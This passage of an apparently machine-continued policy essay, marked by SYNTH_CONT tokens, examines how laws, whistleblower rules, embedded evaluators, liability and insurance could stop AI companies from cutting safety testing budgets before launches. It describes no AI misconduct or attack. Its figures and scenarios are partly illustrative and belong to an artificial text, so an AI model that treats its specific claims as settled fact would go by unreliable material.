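California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires frontier developers with revenue above $500 million to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law requires a company to report its safety spending, spend a minimum amount on safety or keep its safety budget from being used for other work.

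SB 53 can still protect a budget that a company has promised. A large developer must follow its own framework and may not make materially false statements about whether it does. If the framework promises testers four weeks with each finished model, giving them one week breaks the law, but a breach is hard to prove if the framework promises only "sufficient" testing. Cautious lawyers therefore have a reason to keep numbers out of the framework. The penalty is also small. California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.3% of the $390 million that the company in the example gained.

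Some companies may volunteer more detail. METR's (2025) template for safety frameworks, which draws on the European code, has a section on allocating appropriate resources. If a company put numbers in that section, regulators in California could enforce them.

Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also advocates rigorous outside assessment of safety and security practices at the leading companies. Whether an audit reveals a cut to the safety budget depends on what the auditor checks. An auditor who compares a company's conduct with a vague framework may find nothing wrong, even if testers lost most of their time. Comparing the planned and actual dates of every test could reveal the cut in an afternoon, though perhaps months after the launch.

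Requiring companies to report safety spending would be a fairly small step, because some proposals already use research spending to decide which companies to cover. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would cover developers that have large enough models and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* also uses research spending to set the threshold for its disclosure rule. A government that collects the total could ask how much of it went to safety. It would need to set one definition of safety spending for all companies, or their figures would be as hard to compare as Anthropic's 6% and OpenAI's 20%.

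### Staff who report a cut

Regulators may depend on employees to tell them about cuts to safety budgets. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report is true.

Suppose a tester tells the state's attorney general that her team got one week for testing instead of four. If the company's framework promised four weeks, she is reporting a violation and has good protection. If it promised no particular period, she has to argue that the short test created a substantial danger, which is difficult because nobody finished the test. A researcher who loses chips for a long-term alignment project would find that argument even harder to make. The protection also covers only employees responsible for assessing,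 managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents, so it may not cover the infrastructure engineer who moved the chips and knows where they went.

Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, and must tell directors about the reports at least once a quarter. Quarterly reporting is too slow to stop a three-week loan of chips, but it makes repeated loans harder to hide. The European code lists protecting staff from retaliation as one sign of a healthy risk culture, provided they have reasonable grounds for what they tell the authorities (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*).

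### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that signed it could still cut its safety budget without breaking the law.

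Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that the public is at risk if even one company abandons its voluntary commitments, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had already questioned whether the industry should police itself, and pointed out that Amodei was proposing rules for a race his own company was winning.

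The accord also advocated steps similar to embedded evaluation, and Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, Amodei wrote in November. His reason for wanting them applies well to budgets. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", he admitted in September, as quoted by Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. An ordinary auditor has to know which documents exist to ask for them, but an evaluator with an employee's access could see the launch schedule change and the testers lose their chips the next day.

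She could do this only if her access included schedules and chip allocations as well as models. Her access would still achieve little if her contract let her report only to the executives who made the cut. An evaluator whose income depends on the company may also hesitate to annoy it. The European code addresses this by defining an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) reports that Amodei compares embedded evaluators with bank supervision. TD Bank's case shows that such supervision can fail.

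### Amodei's proposals to Congress

On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law. The law would require embedded evaluators. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it, and disclose serious incidents, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve its successors. The government could stop the training or use of a model if its abilities passed certain limits and its safeguards had not improved to match.

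None of these principles sets a minimum safety budget, but two would change how much a company in a hurry values safety work. If a company trained a new frontier model every four months, a wait of 60 to 90 days would keep its newest model out of capability research for half to three-quarters of the time. NTV reports a narrow exemption for safety and alignment tests, so safety researchers could use the model throughout the wait. The power to stop training would go further, because it would give the government control over a safety condition. That power would protect safety teams only if managers expected the government to use it.

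Critics who want stricter rules doubt this is enough. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, thinks nothing in the proposal would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. A pause would remove the launch dates that put pressure on safety testing, but companies with no new products to sell might have less money for research.

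Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, liked much of Amodei's essay but told readers to judge Anthropic by its lobbying. He said the company had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. According to Common Dreams, that draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and promises to make the proposals one of his top priorities. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a cool reception outside Anthropic.

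The US government has already restricted models without a new law. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The department lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. Such intervention can stop a launch, but it gives managers little reason to fund safety work in advance, because they don't know what would satisfy the government.

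### Liability and insurance

InfoCom reports that under Amodei's proposal, a company could have to pay for harm it caused even if it had followed every safety rule. If following the rules made it immune, it would have little reason to spend more on safety than they require. Hyperdimensional argues that American liability law already applies to AI. In a negligence case, a message from a manager who cut tests to keep a launch date would be powerful evidence. The threat of a lawsuit could therefore protect testers, or it could lead managers to avoid putting such decisions in writing.

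An insurer can charge for neglected safety work before the launch, rather than after the harm, as damages do. Suppose a policy covers up to $10 billion of harm, and the insurer thinks that cutting three weeks of testing raises the chance of a full payout by one percentage point. It should charge about $100 million extra. The company would probably pay, because the earlier launch brings in $390 million. The extra premium alone would change its decision only if the policy covered at least $39 billion, more than twice the roughly $16 billion of insurance for a nuclear accident in the United States, including the industry's shared fund.

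An insurer's power to refuse cover may matter more than its prices. If the law forbids a company to launch a frontier model without insurance, and the insurer won't cover the model until testers have had four weeks with it, the company's managers can't waive that condition to launch sooner.

But insurance can make a company less careful, since somebody else pays for accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers do enough to overcome it. They can inspect a company, make it bear part of each loss, require precautions and refuse claims if it breaks the policy's terms. Insurers have done this well in some industries, but in others they have underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged box-ticking that helped clients avoid liability more than it prevented harm.

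Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than a company's customers, because market pressure does little to discourage carelessness about such accidents. Companies also have the least commercial reason to protect tests for these accidents when a model runs late. Trout does not expect an effective insurance market to appear on its own. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund the article.

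The article recommends an insurance mandate that covers only catastrophic risks and leads the few major developers to form a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers. A disaster at OpenAI could then raise Anthropic's costs, which would give Anthropic a reason to care whether OpenAI's testers had enough time. A single insurer would also have no competitors to undercut by ignoring bad practices. The mandate would bar a company from using an insurer that it alone owns, because the company would then be inspecting itself.

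Even a well-designed insurance mandate would fail if the insurer couldn't see the safety budget. A company might describe generous testing when it buys a one-year policy, then rush the tests six months later to launch a late model. The policy would have to cover each launch separately or require the company to report changes. Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes to base premiums on, and no premium reflects harm beyond the policy's limit.

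### Objections to outside requirements

Writing reports for regulators takes time away from safety research, and the loss wouldn't show in a budget, because both count as safety work. Suppose three governments each want a separate report on every new model, each report occupies two specialists for a month, and the company releases four models a year. The reports take 24 person-months a year, or two full-time jobs. That is 5% of a team of 40, which seems tolerable if the reports expose serious cuts, but 25% of a team of eight. Governments could reduce the burden by accepting one another's reports.

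The same arithmetic supports the complaint that rules favour large companies. Brivael Le Pogam, who cofounded an AI video company, argues that frontier labs with many lawyers would write the rules and shut others out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Revenue thresholds like California's exempt most startups from the heaviest duties, so the disadvantage would fall mainly on companies that have just passed them. Hot Air, a conservative site, alleges that the evaluators would largely be people with personal or financial ties to Anthropic. The article is openly hostile, but conflicts of interest are a reasonable worry in such a small field.

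David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, predicts that models would wait in a queue for government tests, like drivers at a licensing office, and that China would win the AI race (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026)). A queue could also create schedule pressure. If a company that missed its slot had to wait two months for another, its managers would want the internal tests finished in time, whatever those tests had found. A government could promise quick decisions instead, but drugs that American regulators approved just before their own deadlines seem to have had more safety problems later.

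The hardest objection to answer comes from Westover and Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, who argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be, according to Common Dreams. They fear that companies would carry on dangerously with an official "stamp of approval". This is a serious problem for any rule that depends on judging a model's safety, including Amodei's power to block training. It is less serious for rules about resources, because an official who can't judge an alignment experiment can still check whether testers got the 20 days and the chips that the company had planned for them. A regulator would still need some specialists of its own to tell whether the testers used the time well.
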